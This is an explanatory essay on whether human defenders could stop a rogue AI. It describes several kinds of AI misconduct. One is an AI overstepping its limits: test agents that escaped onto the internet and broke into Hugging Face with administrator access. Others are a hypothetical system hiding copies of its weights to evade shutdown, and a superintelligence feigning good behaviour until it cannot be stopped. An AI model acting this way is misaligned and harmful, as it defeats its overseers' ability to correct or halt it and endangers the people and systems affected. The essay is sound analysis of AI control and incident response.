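# Human Defenders Against a Misaligned AI: Whether They Will Be Needed and Whether They Could Succeed

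## What a human defender against AI would be

A human defender against AI is a person, team or institution whose job is to stop an AI system that is already acting outside human control. If such a system were breaking into computers, copying itself or ignoring orders to stop, someone would have to respond, but it is not obvious who that would be or whether they could act fast enough.

A human defender would act after two kinds of safeguard had failed. The first is alignment, which means building AI systems whose aims match what people intend. The second is keeping a system harmless even if its aims are wrong. Most AI safety research deals with these safeguards, and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) points out that very little of it covers what people should do once both have failed.

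### The terms

An AI model on its own turns input into output, such as a question into an answer. It becomes an AI agent when someone gives it a task and tools, such as a web browser, an email account or the ability to run programs, and lets it take many steps without directing each one. According to the glossary of *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an agent may also delegate work to other agents. A defender may therefore have no single program to switch off.

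A misaligned AI pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend, which can happen without malice on anyone's part. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was in the same spot in every training level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Its makers thought they had taught it to collect coins, but it had learned to go to a particular place. The agent was misaligned but posed no threat, since misalignment concerns a system's aims and not how much it can do.

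A rogue AI is an AI system acting outside human control, whether or not it is trying to cause harm. Other writers define the term differently, which changes what a defender would face. Bengio's *How Rogue AIs may Arise* defines a "potentially rogue AI" as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humanity. This includes a system that faithfully carries out a genocidal owner's orders, but excludes one that escapes and then does little. When a system obeys its owner, the police can arrest that owner or another state can threaten them. Defenders don't have that option against a system no one controls. Gruetzemacher reserves "rogue AI" for the worst case, a capable and deeply embedded system that actively resists people, and calls a system that resists but is not seriously hard to contain a "nuisance rogue". The first, broader definition is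 more useful for thinking about defenders because they may not know at first what the system's goals are or how capable it is.

Loss of control is the most serious of these terms. Bengio and colleagues define it as when one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Their glossary has a slightly looser definition, with "no clear path to regaining control". An agent that deletes the wrong files until its user shuts it down does not qualify, and they treat that kind of failure as a reliability problem.

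Under this definition, whether an escape counts as loss of control depends on the defenders, because it depends on how hard people would find the escape to reverse. The same runaway agent could be only a nuisance if responders were prepared, but a catastrophe if they were not. Bengio and colleagues think that, to cause loss of control, a system would have to evade oversight, carry out long plans and stop people from using countermeasures, meaning any steps to halt or limit it once it has begun to act. In February 2026 they judged that existing systems showed early signs of these capabilities, at levels too low for loss of control. They made that judgement before the incidents of mid-2026, which included the intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

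Gruetzemacher separates the two cases in the phrase "extremely costly or impossible". If regaining control would be extremely costly, society needs a plan and people to carry it out. If it would be impossible, a response plan is useless by definition, and the only useful work is to harden power stations, networks and automated machinery beforehand so that an AI system cannot seize them. That work might turn an impossible case into a costly one. Defenders who act during the emergency are therefore needed only when regaining control is difficult but possible. Nobody knows how many scenarios meet that condition, and people who expect AI systems far beyond human intelligence often think almost none do.

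### Adversarial and accidental loss of control

In adversarial loss of control, an AI system works against the people trying to control it. One of Gruetzemacher's examples is a system that splits up its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and hides the pieces on thousands of household devices, along with a small program that monitors the news. When the program detects signs that people are relaxing their emergency measures, it reassembles the system.

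Accidental loss of control happens without any system trying to escape, when many systems interact too fast for people to step in or when people have come to depend on them too heavily to turn them off. The American stock market crash of 6 May 2010 is a small example of the first kind. Share prices collapsed and then recovered much of the loss in about 36 minutes. The Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points, roughly 9%, mostly within minutes. Explanations differ, and some involve deliberate manipulation as well as faults in automatic trading. Gruetzemacher uses flash crashes as the analogy for what he calls a cascade event, a feedback loop among AI systems that moves too fast for human oversight and has no strategy behind it.

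Loss of control over AI can happen slowly, over years, as people lose the skills to run things themselves or can no longer agree to switch the systems off. Bengio and colleagues call loss of control through over-reliance "passive" and mostly set it aside to focus on systems that actively undermine control.

The two cases call for different responses because an adversary adapts, while the feedback loop between the trading programs stops once the links between them are cut. For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers that people set up in advance, that trip automatically, and that operators can reset quickly. Stock exchanges already have them in the form of trading halts, and nuclear reactors have emergency shutdown systems. Against an adversary, he recommends measures of increasing severity, each of which stays in force until someone has verified that the danger is over.

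An adversary also makes the job longer. Containment means cutting a rogue AI off from the computers, networks or power it needs, but copies may survive and become dangerous again when power is restored. Neutralisation means removing the contained system so that it does not return. After an accident, this may only require disabling whatever let the systems coordinate. After an adversarial attack, it might require searching a very large number of devices for software that a person or an AI designed to be hard to find.

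The distinction might be hard to draw in the first hours of an emergency. Gruetzemacher describes a condition in which deeply embedded AI systems together produce behaviour that looks adversarial but results from sheer complexity. Responders who mistake a hostile AI for a malfunction and reset the circuit breaker leave it free to act. The opposite mistake may lead them to needlessly cut off networks and electricity that hospitals depend on.

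### An expert, a team or an institution

The simplest defender could be a single expert who understands a type of system well enough to say what is happening and what might stop it. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) suggests a modest version of this, in which a company in an emergency could call on outside specialists, from government or independent organisations, to help patch a model or advise on the response. It also recommends vetting them beforehand, which makes sense because a company is unlikely to give a stranger access to its most valuable model during a crisis. But an expert mostly gives advice, and one person has no authority over data centres and cannot be in several at once.

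A response team on call can do more, provided it includes the people who run the machines. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* divides the work between two kinds of company. The developer revokes or restricts access to the model causing the emergency, as AI companies have already done in comparatively minor incidents. The compute providers, who rent out the hardware that models run on, suspend the machines the model needs to spread. This power comes from ownership and extends only to the owners' machines, so the team can't reach a copy of the model on a computer in an uncooperative country or on a stolen server.

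That is the main argument for a standing institution with legal powers. Such a body could order a shutdown that a company did not want, and it could agree in advance with other governments on what each would do if a system crossed their borders. It would also have to answer for the damage its orders caused.

The best-known call for a standing institution comes from Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the international report. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' interview with him, *‘AI Godfather’ Yoshua Bengio* (2023), used the phrase "a humanity defense organization" in its headline. Bengio (2023), *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, sets out the fuller plan. It argues that regulation will have gaps because some countries will have weak rules, some companies and armies will cut corners to compete, and criminals will ignore the rules. Bengio therefore thinks humanity needs a "Plan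 B", and he proposes a network of nonprofit laboratories in several democracies with the single mission of defending humanity against rogue AIs. Governments would provide most of the funding but would not run the laboratories. An umbrella organisation would coordinate them and set their safety standards.

The laboratories Bengio proposes would be a standing institution, more like a weapons laboratory than a police force. They would develop countermeasures, largely in secret, and work with the security agencies of the member countries to deploy them. Those governments would presumably keep the authority to switch anything off. Bengio wants the laboratories to be independent because he worries about what a government or a company would do with the most powerful AI in the world, and that worry is hard to reconcile with giving the laboratories powers of compulsion.

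An institution could keep a team on standby, and the team could have a list of experts to call. The institution does not need to be new, since a country might give the task to its existing cybersecurity agency.

### People who act and people who command AI tools

In each of these forms, people might do the work themselves, as when an engineer revokes a model's access or disconnects a server, or they might have AI systems do it. Bengio doubts that humans acting alone will be enough. Against an enemy smarter than humans, he writes, "it seems logical to employ assistance that also surpasses human intelligence", and his laboratories exist largely to build that assistance. People would choose the objective and give permission, and the defensive AIs would carry out the defense.

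People who use AI to defend themselves might not stay in command of it. Tool AI, a narrow system with little or no freedom to act, is the easiest kind to control, but it may not be able to counter an inventive opponent. Gruetzemacher considers a "hunter/killer" AI, an idea he takes from a researcher at the policy institute RAND, which would track down and delete a rogue AI on the systems where it had spread. He thinks it would probably have to be as unconstrained as its target to be effective, so a defender who released one would have to worry about it as well as the rogue AI. Bengio acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to build an AI that is guaranteed to stay aligned, and that a defensive AI could itself go rogue.

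Bengio and colleagues' glossary defines control as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, including by adjusting or halting it. By that test, people who can still halt their defensive AI are commanding it, but if they can only watch, the AI is the defender. Circuit breakers don't fit either case very well, because the human decision comes months or years earlier, when someone sets the threshold at which the breaker trips.

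### The picture from fiction

Much of the popular image dates from 1984. In William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer*, an agency called the Turing Police monitors artificial intelligences to keep them from growing too powerful. An AI named Wintermute wants to merge with its other half, which the law forbids. It cannot get around the restrictions alone, so it recruits people, including a hacker and a mercenary, and succeeds with their help. In *The Terminator*, released the same year, a human resistance fights an army of machines after a military computer has destroyed most of civilisation.

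In present-day proposals, defenders act earlier than the resistance in *The Terminator*, which starts fighting after the catastrophe. A real defender would have to act before an AI system had won, and some scholars expect a real takeover to succeed or fail quickly, with no long war. Gibson's Turing Police work mostly on prevention, through surveillance and enforcement. Gruetzemacher would have responders target what an AI system needs to run, such as data centres, networks and electricity, which is more like running a power grid in an emergency than like combat. In Gibson's plot, a rogue AI has human accomplices, a possibility the technical proposals can easily miss.

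In the opinion piece *Does Australia need its own Turing Police?*, Roberts, a communications consultant who has worked for defence companies, calls for a real version of the fictional Turing Police. He suggests covert teams to attack hostile data centres, along with economic sanctions and operations by Australia's cyber agency. But he is mainly concerned with AI in the hands of a hostile state, so his proposal is closer to stopping the spread of nuclear weapons than to stopping a system nobody controls. He also concedes that nobody can say how well such measures would work without much more research.

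### Four questions

Whether the world needs human defenders, and whether they could succeed, comes down to four questions.

- Will an active response be needed at all? Prevention might hold, or the systems that slip out might be too weak to matter.
- Must people carry it out? Automatic brakes and defensive AIs could be faster, in which case people would matter mainly for what they had built and authorised beforehand.
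- Does it need a dedicated body? AI developers, cloud companies and existing agencies already hold many of the switches, so a new organisation would have to bring something they lack.
- Could it work? People would have to notice the problem, agree on what it was and act on enough machines before the system spread further, without doing more damage than the system itself.

Arguments and calculations can show what would follow if AI systems had certain abilities, and where physical limits would slow them down. Contests between people and machines show how much a skill gap matters when both sides follow fixed rules. Incidents show what responders managed against the systems of 2026, and crisis exercises show how officials decide under pressure. Technical assessments show which countermeasures are feasible and at what cost, and existing organisations and laws show who could order a response.

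## Arguments over whether a defender will be needed

### The case for a defender

The case for preparing human defenders has four premises. The first three come largely from Bengio's *AI and Catastrophic Risk*.

1. Many people and organisations will run AI systems capable of serious harm.
2. Efforts to stop those systems from going rogue will fail somewhere.
3. A single failure could harm a very large number of people.
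4. People who act after the failure could greatly reduce the harm, and would do better if they had prepared.

Bengio more or less takes the last premise for granted, and most of the disagreement is about it.

Some evidence already suggests that many people will run dangerous systems without supervision. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* describes programs that direct groups of AI agents to probe computer networks for weaknesses. Developers wrote them for legitimate security testing, but criminals soon adopted them, often pairing them with freely downloadable models or with access from illegal resellers. Infrawatch, a security firm, counted 10,848 such services on 8,105 machines. Some presumably belong to honest testers, and they are not rogue AIs, because people choose their targets. But no AI company can supervise someone who runs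 a downloaded model on their own computer.

Prevention could fail even if researchers learn to build safe AI, because they can't make everyone else build it that way. Bengio's *How Rogue AIs may Arise* points out that if a recipe for a rogue AI became public, one or a few people who wanted mass death could be enough to cause it. He thinks nuclear weapons are different because they take huge amounts of money and expertise, and each one destroys only a city or a region. He also expects accidents, for instance when an army gives an AI more autonomy to make it better at cyberwar. Regulation would help, but in an interview quoted in The Decoder's *Yoshua Bengio fears catastrophic AI risks, calls for 'defense of humanity' organization*, Bengio equates reducing the probability of a catastrophe with delaying it.

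Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 operators each have a one-in-1,000 chance per year of losing control of a dangerous system, and that their failures are independent. The chance of at least one failure in a year is then about 63% (1 − 0.999^1000). Cutting each operator's risk tenfold lowers this to about 10% a year, but a failure within seven years is still more likely than not. Real failures would not be independent, because most operators would run copies of a few models, and copies of the same model share its flaws. This makes a year without any failure more likely, but it also means that many systems could fail at once.

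The harm from one failure is harder to estimate. Bengio expects a rogue AI to have advantages no human criminal has, because it could copy itself onto many computers and pool what the copies learn. He imagines millions of computer viruses coordinated in ways no human team could devise, and AI systems that help make biological weapons or eventually make them unaided. How much of this a single system could do depends partly on physical limits and partly on who or what opposes it. A system that faced only people could hide on a few computers and wait, but one that faced many equally capable AI systems, with far more computers between them, would be more like a lone criminal in a well-policed city. Shutting down every AI system to deprive the rogue one of computing power would therefore also remove the systems best able to find it.

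Bengio argues that countermeasures are needed because even a tiny probability of human extinction or nuclear war is unacceptable. That justifies spending something on them, but it doesn't determine how to divide money and talent between prevention and response. If p is the chance of a failure, H the harm it would do if nobody responded, and r the fraction of that harm responders could avert, then the expected harm is roughly p × (1 − r) × H. Halving p therefore does as much good as raising r from zero to one half. Someone who thinks r will stay near zero whatever people do should put everything into lowering p.

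### Prevention as the only chance

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, hold roughly that position. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that if anyone uses methods like today's to build a superintelligence, an AI that is better than people at almost every mental task, it will kill everyone, and no human resistance would stop it. They compare the contest to chess against the best chess program, where a human player can't predict the program's moves but can predict that it will win.

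A system that capable would also predict that people would shut it down if they discovered its goals, so it would have a strong reason to behave well until people could no longer stop it. An emergency team might never be called, or might be called only after the AI had secured what it needed.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that people would have no chance to learn from their mistakes. They compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but mostly can't repair after launch. Developers can test their methods on weak AI systems, but those methods then have to work the first time on a system strong enough to win. Defenders have the same problem. A team that had stopped ten weak rogue AIs would have learned a lot about procedure, but perhaps little about whether it could stop a much stronger one.

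They propose an international ban on building superintelligence, with monitoring of advanced AI chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on illegal data centres. Enforcing the ban would take many people, including inspectors, intelligence officers and officials prepared to order a strike. They would not be defenders in the strict sense, since their opponents would be the humans trying to build a superintelligence. But the ban would still require a standing institution with the power to shut down computers, and would require it sooner than Bengio's plan does.

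The argument that defenders come too late holds only for systems so capable that no response could matter. Weaker systems might go rogue first. A model whose developer will replace it within months might gamble on poor odds rather than wait, because it may never get a better chance and its successor may not share its aims. An AI that follows a murderous owner's orders doesn't choose when to act. Either could kill many people without coming close to taking over the world, and a prepared response could save some of them even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about superintelligence.

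They could answer that surviving these smaller disasters only buys time. That is true, but a ban would also need time. The disagreement therefore depends partly on how long AI systems will be able to do serious damage while people can still stop them. Defenders could prevent a great deal of harm if that period lasts for decades, but a few months would barely be enough for a new institution to hire its staff. Bengio asks governments to fund both prevention and response at the same time, through regulation, safety research and countermeasures.

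### Ordinary security

Other sceptics doubt the need for the opposite reason. They expect organisations to be able to manage AI attacks with security measures they already know about, and the British government has given them some good evidence. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises organisations on computer security, issued guidance on attacks by AI agents. The agency said that good security practice would prevent nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it had seen, as CyberScoop reported that month in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) makes much the same point in its title.

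The details in Infosecurity Magazine support this. The attackers' agents mostly got in through default or leaked passwords and badly configured systems, and the measures in the NCSC's plan don't require a new kind of defender. Most of the plan's eight points are familiar advice, such as taking services off the public internet, limiting how many requests an account can make and fixing known weaknesses. It also suggests planting tripwires where no legitimate user would go, so that an agent that touches one sets off an alarm and wastes some of its limited attempts.

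However, the attackers in these cases were people using cheap tools against easy targets. The finding is weak evidence about what a more capable system would do once the easy targets were gone. Good practice would also prevent attacks only if organisations followed it, and a great many do not.

As recently as April, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, was reporting tests on a small, weakly defended network. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026) describes a harder test the institute has run since, on a simulated company network called Zero Energy that had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into it without human help in every run they completed. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in every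 attempt.

The testers had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and they had not designed Zero Energy as a perfect copy of a working company network, though Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thought it might be more secure than many real ones. He also said the results were not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. That caveat is reassuring, but it equally supports the case for human defenders, because the test suggests that a well-configured network may no longer be safe on its own, at least against the best models. The test leaves open how much difference alert people would make.

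Haigh still maintains that the necessary tools and standards exist, and that organisations must now apply them more urgently. But his advice includes fixing flaws within hours instead of days, monitoring systems continuously, and isolating a compromised system while keeping critical services running, which requires somebody to be on duty. The case for ordinary security is therefore a stronger argument against creating a new body than against having people ready to respond.

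The advice also has a gap, because each organisation that follows it protects only its own network. Nothing in the NCSC's eight points would remove a rogue AI from a rented server or from the computer of someone who didn't care that it was there. The AI could keep trying other targets for as long as it had machines to run on. Whether that matters depends on how many of those targets are badly protected and on whether the AI gets better at attacking in the meantime.

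### The argument that only AI can stop AI

Many people think defenders will need AI to counter AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. If AI systems find flaws in software faster than programmers can repair them, only other AI systems could repair them in time. Bengio gives the example of AI "trolls" on social media that study each person they try to influence and then hold long conversations with them. No human team could read all those conversations, let alone answer them.

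The comparison works best inside computer networks, where an attack may be over before anyone reads the alert. It is less convincing for physical measures. Disconnecting a data centre takes a person with access and authority, and a faster adviser does not help much if officials need a day to agree. Even for networks, the comparison leaves a decision to people, since police with cars still decide whom to chase. People could hand over the chase and keep that decision, but only if the decision can wait for them.

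In a 2019 post, *The strategy-stealing assumption*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a more theoretical reason to expect AI defenders to succeed. The assumption is that for any strategy a misaligned AI could use to gain influence over the future, people with aligned AI could use a similar one to gain similar influence. If that holds, well-behaved AI systems that began with 99% of the world's computers and money should end up with about 99% of the influence, and a single rogue system would stay a small problem. Christiano also discusses many ways the assumption could fail.

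Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, argues in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022) that the well-behaved systems could still lose. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of human mental work.) He supposes that careful developers have learned to control their own AI and that someone careless has not. The careful side may have more resources, but it also has handicaps.

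Attackers have an advantage because a defender has to protect every power station, water supply and human body, while an attacker needs only one way through. Releasing a dangerous virus, for example, is much easier than protecting eight billion people from it. Security planners often rely on several imperfect layers of defence, expecting each to catch some of what the others miss. That works when an attack has to get through all the layers, but if a biological attack alone were enough for a takeover, even perfect cybersecurity would not prevent it.

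The law also handicaps a defending AI, because a court can hold its owner responsible for what it does. If a rogue AI breaks into a server and copies itself there, a defending AI that follows it in commits the same offence, unless the server's owner agrees or the authorities in that country permit it. The rogue AI can also steal money and threaten people. The defending AI has advantages of its own, including legal income, public trust and help from the police, but nobody has measured whether these outweigh the legal constraints.

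Caution may be the hardest obstacle to overcome. People who don't fully trust their AI will rightly refuse to let it take drastic steps. Suppose a defending AI advised its owners to disable a large part of the internet because a dangerous system would probably appear there next month. The owners could not easily check the advice, and following it would cause a disaster if it was wrong. The sensible response is to ask for more evidence, which gives the attacker more time.

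Ordinary companies already have trouble using AI for defence. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, attributed the problem more to organisational politics than to technology in the agency's September 2026 post *One does not simply defend agentically*, according to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*. Defenders can't use AI the way attackers do, because they have to avoid breaking the systems they protect. Chismon warned that AI-enabled attacks would grow while automated defence "might struggle to keep up" unless defenders changed their approach.

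The NCSC's solution is to estimate how risky each defensive action is and automate the safest first, which often means actions that only advise a human rather than change anything directly. Chismon would like researchers to find ways to prove that an action is safe. For example, an AI might examine a program and identify every network connection it could make, so that blocking all others would break nothing. The NCSC's account is close to Byrnes's worry about caution, and it comes from officials who deal with real attacks. But companies are weighing a possible attack against disruption to their business that is certain. In a national emergency they would probably accept more disruption, although they would then be using automated defences that they had never dared to test.

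### Defence spread across society

Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is more hopeful in *My response to AI 2027*. *AI 2027* is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In its worse ending, an AI called Consensus-1 spreads factories and solar panels across the world. In mid-2030 it secretly infects almost everyone with biological weapons and then triggers them. Buterin objects that the scenario gives one AI enormous powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to put sensors and air filters in people's buildings.

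He makes a rough calculation for airborne disease. Better air in buildings might cut transmission by a factor of 4, tests that tell people within hours that they are infected by a factor of 3, and modest improvements to people's immune defences by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these would cut transmission by a factor of 18. In a population without immunity, one person with measles typically infects 12 to 18 others. An 18-fold cut would reduce that to at most one, which is roughly the point at which an outbreak stops growing.

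The multiplication assumes that nearly everyone has these protections and that they work independently of one another. It also uses natural diseases as the benchmark, but an AI that knew about the filters and tests could design a pathogen to get around them. Buterin hopes for a high chance that an attack would at least partly fail, which might deter an AI that already held a powerful position. He does not claim that people would come out of a biological war well. The deterrence argument seems reasonable for an AI with a lot to lose, but the risk of failure would do less to deter one that expected its developer to delete it soon.

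On cybersecurity, Buterin concedes that an attacker who alone has a superhuman bug-finder will find many bugs. But if everyone has one, he argues, developers can run it before they release software, and eventually few serious flaws will be left for attackers. The Zero Energy test fits his first point. OpenAI's customers also have access to the Astra models, so a network's owner could in principle look for the same weaknesses, but would have to do so before an attacker used them.

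To counter manipulation, he proposes that people have personal AI systems on their own devices that check what they read and hear. A very persuasive AI would then face a person helped by a slightly less capable AI. He thinks getting everyone to adopt this quickly would be very hard, and suggests that protecting politicians, civil servants and key company staff might be enough for a while.

Buterin's defences can work only if the hostile AI does not already control the bodies that provide physical security around the world, cannot hack all of their defences at once, and does not control information so completely that nobody wants to resist. He says pessimists usually assume that defending against hacking and persuasion is hopeless.

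Buterin would rather "armor the sheep" than "hunt down all the wolves", which partly answers Byrnes. Law and caution mainly restrain defenders who pursue a rogue AI onto other people's machines. They are much less of an obstacle to people who install air filters in their own buildings or repair their own software. But protection does not remove the attacker, so it has to keep working against a system that may be improving. The attacker also keeps its advantage wherever protection is slow or difficult. Buterin says his argument gets stronger the longer powerful AI takes to arrive, and he admits that many of his measures would be unrealistic to deploy quickly now.

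Buterin and Byrnes also assume different gaps between the strongest AI and the rest. Buterin agrees that defence is unrealistic if one actor gets far ahead of everyone else. The leading companies have lately been only a few months apart, but if AI begins to do most AI research, progress could become so fast that a few months' lead would mean a very large difference in ability. Everyone else's defensive AI might then be useless against the leader's, and people would have to rely on the leading company's AI to protect them from that same company's AI.

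If Buterin is right, most of the defending happens before any emergency, and software developers, public health officials and building engineers do it. Few of them would call themselves defenders against AI. A response team would still have work to do, but much less would depend on it.

### The danger of an over-powerful defender

A defender that could defeat any rogue AI could probably also defeat a government, so the objection that it would itself be a threat applies most to the proposals most likely to work. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an extreme version of such a defender in *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity Until It's Better Understood?* (2012). His "AI Nanny" would be somewhat smarter than people, control robots and a worldwide surveillance system, and prevent anyone from building more powerful AI until people understood the subject better.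 Goertzel wanted to program it to hand over control within 200 years.

Whoever builds the Nanny must first solve the problem of controlling a superhuman AI, which was the reason for wanting a Nanny. "AI police" proposals are meant to avoid this by using only narrow AI, which would predict who was about to build something dangerous and stop them. In one version, a nuclear power's intelligence service uses narrow AI to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, then places every potential builder under constant watch.

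That may be easier to control technically, but it is much worse politically. An intelligence service that had overpowered all its rivals would be under no pressure to watch only AI developers, and it could use the same cameras and data to find protest movements. Bengio argues that authoritarian governments would also handle powerful AI badly because nobody corrects their mistakes. They tend to put their own survival first and to act too confidently on a single interpretation of events. Buterin adds that a powerful AI could subvert a centralised defence and use it to attack. A worldwide surveillance system would be very useful to a rogue AI that captured it.

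Bengio's answer is to have several defenders. If one of the laboratories he proposes accidentally created a rogue AI, it would face the others' AI systems, which would be at least as capable because the laboratories would share their progress. If one democracy collapsed, the remaining countries could balance its power. The rules would forbid the laboratories from using their AI for military or economic dominance, and a link to a body such as the United Nations would help keep a few rich countries from taking control.

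Having several laboratories build defensive AI systems protects better against a single bad ruler than against a bad design. Laboratories that share methods may also share mistakes, and AI systems trained in similar ways might have similar hidden aims. The defensive systems could then fail together, or even cooperate against the people who built them. Keeping the laboratories' methods separate would reduce that risk, but it would also slow research and could let one laboratory pull ahead.

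Bengio wants the laboratories to work in secret because a rogue AI could read anything on the internet and plan around it. He also expects people to build rogue AI from published research, and wants secrecy to keep defensive AI ahead of it. But that secrecy would make it hard for the public to check whether a laboratory with the world's most capable AI was keeping to its mission. Outside inspectors with security clearance could do some of this checking, as they do for weapons programmes, though they would depend on the laboratory to explain what they were looking at.

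Another reply is to limit defensive AI systems to policing other AI, with no authority over people. But AI systems run on machines that people and companies own, so a search for hidden copies would involve looking through those machines. A government could require a warrant for each machine, but this would slow the search. It could also restrict defenders to tool AI, though they would then be weaker.

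These replies reduce the danger without removing it, and most of them make the defender slower or less capable. Human responders who can isolate machines for a limited time, and must justify doing so afterwards, would threaten democracy far less than a Nanny would, but they would also be less useful against the kind of system that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. People who think such a system is likely soon will be tempted to accept a more dangerous defender, whereas Buterin wants to make society harder to attack so that nobody has to accept one.

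### How soon the need could arise

As of late 2026, nobody had shown that existing AI systems could cause a catastrophe on their own initiative. One of the more careful assessments comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot assessment of the risks from misaligned agents at work inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. AI companies use their newest models internally before they release them, so a company's own staff might be the first people to face a rogue AI.

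In October METR looked more closely at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic's August risk report covers three threats, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026): misalignment in high-stakes settings, AI that automates research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR said its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. METR gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

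Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR's review questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

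If the models are safe mainly because they can't do enough damage, then each improvement in their abilities makes them less safe. METR also investigated how fast those abilities are growing at Anthropic. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, it found that they were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's contribution to AI research probably explained most of the acceleration. It saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, although Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks from the published report. Mowshowitz noted that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration.

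Progress on a general measure of ability doesn't translate directly into danger, since a model could become twice as good at programming and be no better at hiding from its developer. But the pace of progress affects how much time there is to prepare. Setting up an institution with legal powers and reaching agreements between governments could easily take several years. If METR is right about both the source of the present safety and the pace of improvement, governments that wait for clear evidence of a catastrophic threat would probably start too late. They also might not get clear evidence, because METR doubts that Anthropic's methods would reveal a rise in the risk. METR's October judgement also did not cover other companies' models or models that people download and run themselves.

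## Calculations of speed and scale, and the physical limits on an AI

Governments may have years to prepare for a rogue AI, but responders may have only hours once it starts acting. How much harm they can prevent depends on how quickly they respond, how much damage the AI can do in the meantime, and whether it is copying itself.

### The cost of delay

Responders have to detect that something is wrong, verify that the alarm is real, decide what to do, and then do it. If the system causes harm at a steady rate, the harm done before containment is roughly:

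harm ≈ rate of harmful action × (detection time + verification time + decision time + action time)

An hour saved on any of these steps is worth the same, so responders gain most by shortening whichever step takes longest.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* dates the first known action to 02:28 UTC on 9 July, and Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* gives a total of about 17,600 actions over 4.5 days. That is 108 hours, so the agents took about 163 actions an hour.

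OpenAI now expects its staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. At the average rate, the agents would take about 80 actions in that half hour. OpenAI's monitoring system may also need up to 30 minutes to notify anyone, so the agents could take about 160 actions over an hour before the activity is paused.

In the real incident, detection took much longer than that. An alert from OpenAI's monitoring led the company to discover its own role on 19 July, ten days after the first action, and responders were shutting down the agents' footholds by the early hours of 20 July. At 163 actions an hour, detecting an intrusion one day sooner would prevent about 3,900 actions, nearly 50 times as many as removing the half-hour wait. OpenAI believes that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before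 the agents breached Hugging Face. But an early alert helps only if people act on it, and on 27 June OpenAI's staff had traced suspicious scanning of its network to the same type of test and advised that there was no need to stop it.

The number of actions is a poor measure of harm because the damage came from the few that worked. Most of the 17,600 actions failed, Fortune (2026) reported, and the agents ran all their destructive commands to the cloud systems as simulations. Hugging Face sorted the actions into 6,280 groups, presumably because many were variations on the same attempt. According to OpenAI, the agents went from running code on a single Hugging Face worker to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours. At the average rate, they would have taken about 2,100 actions in 13 hours, or 12% of the total.

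Harm may therefore stay close to zero while a system looks for a way in, then jump when it finds one. A thousand failed logins might do no damage, while a single command to release a pathogen could kill millions. A better estimate would multiply each action's chance of success by the damage it would do and add up the results, but nobody knows those numbers during an attack. A half-hour wait may be reasonable for an agent confined to a test network but far too long for one that can already operate a chemical plant.

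### Growth and removal

If the system copies itself, the rate of harm rises while responders are still working. If the number of copies doubles every d hours, a delay of t hours multiplies it by 2^(t/d). Each copy produces new ones at an average rate of ln 2/d (about 0.693/d) per hour, so the total shrinks only if responders remove copies at a higher hourly rate per existing copy.

The doubling times in this table are illustrative, since nobody has measured one for a rogue AI at large.

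| Doubling time | Copies after 24 hours, starting from one | Copies after 72 hours | Removal rate needed, per copy per hour | Average time allowed to remove each copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 16 | 4,096 | above 0.116 | under 8.7 hours |
| 24 hours | 2 | 8 | above 0.029 | under 35 hours |

The last column shows the average time a copy takes to make one new copy. If responders remove copies within that time, on average, each generation is smaller than the one before and the outbreak dies out. The time starts when a copy is made, so it includes how long responders take to detect it.

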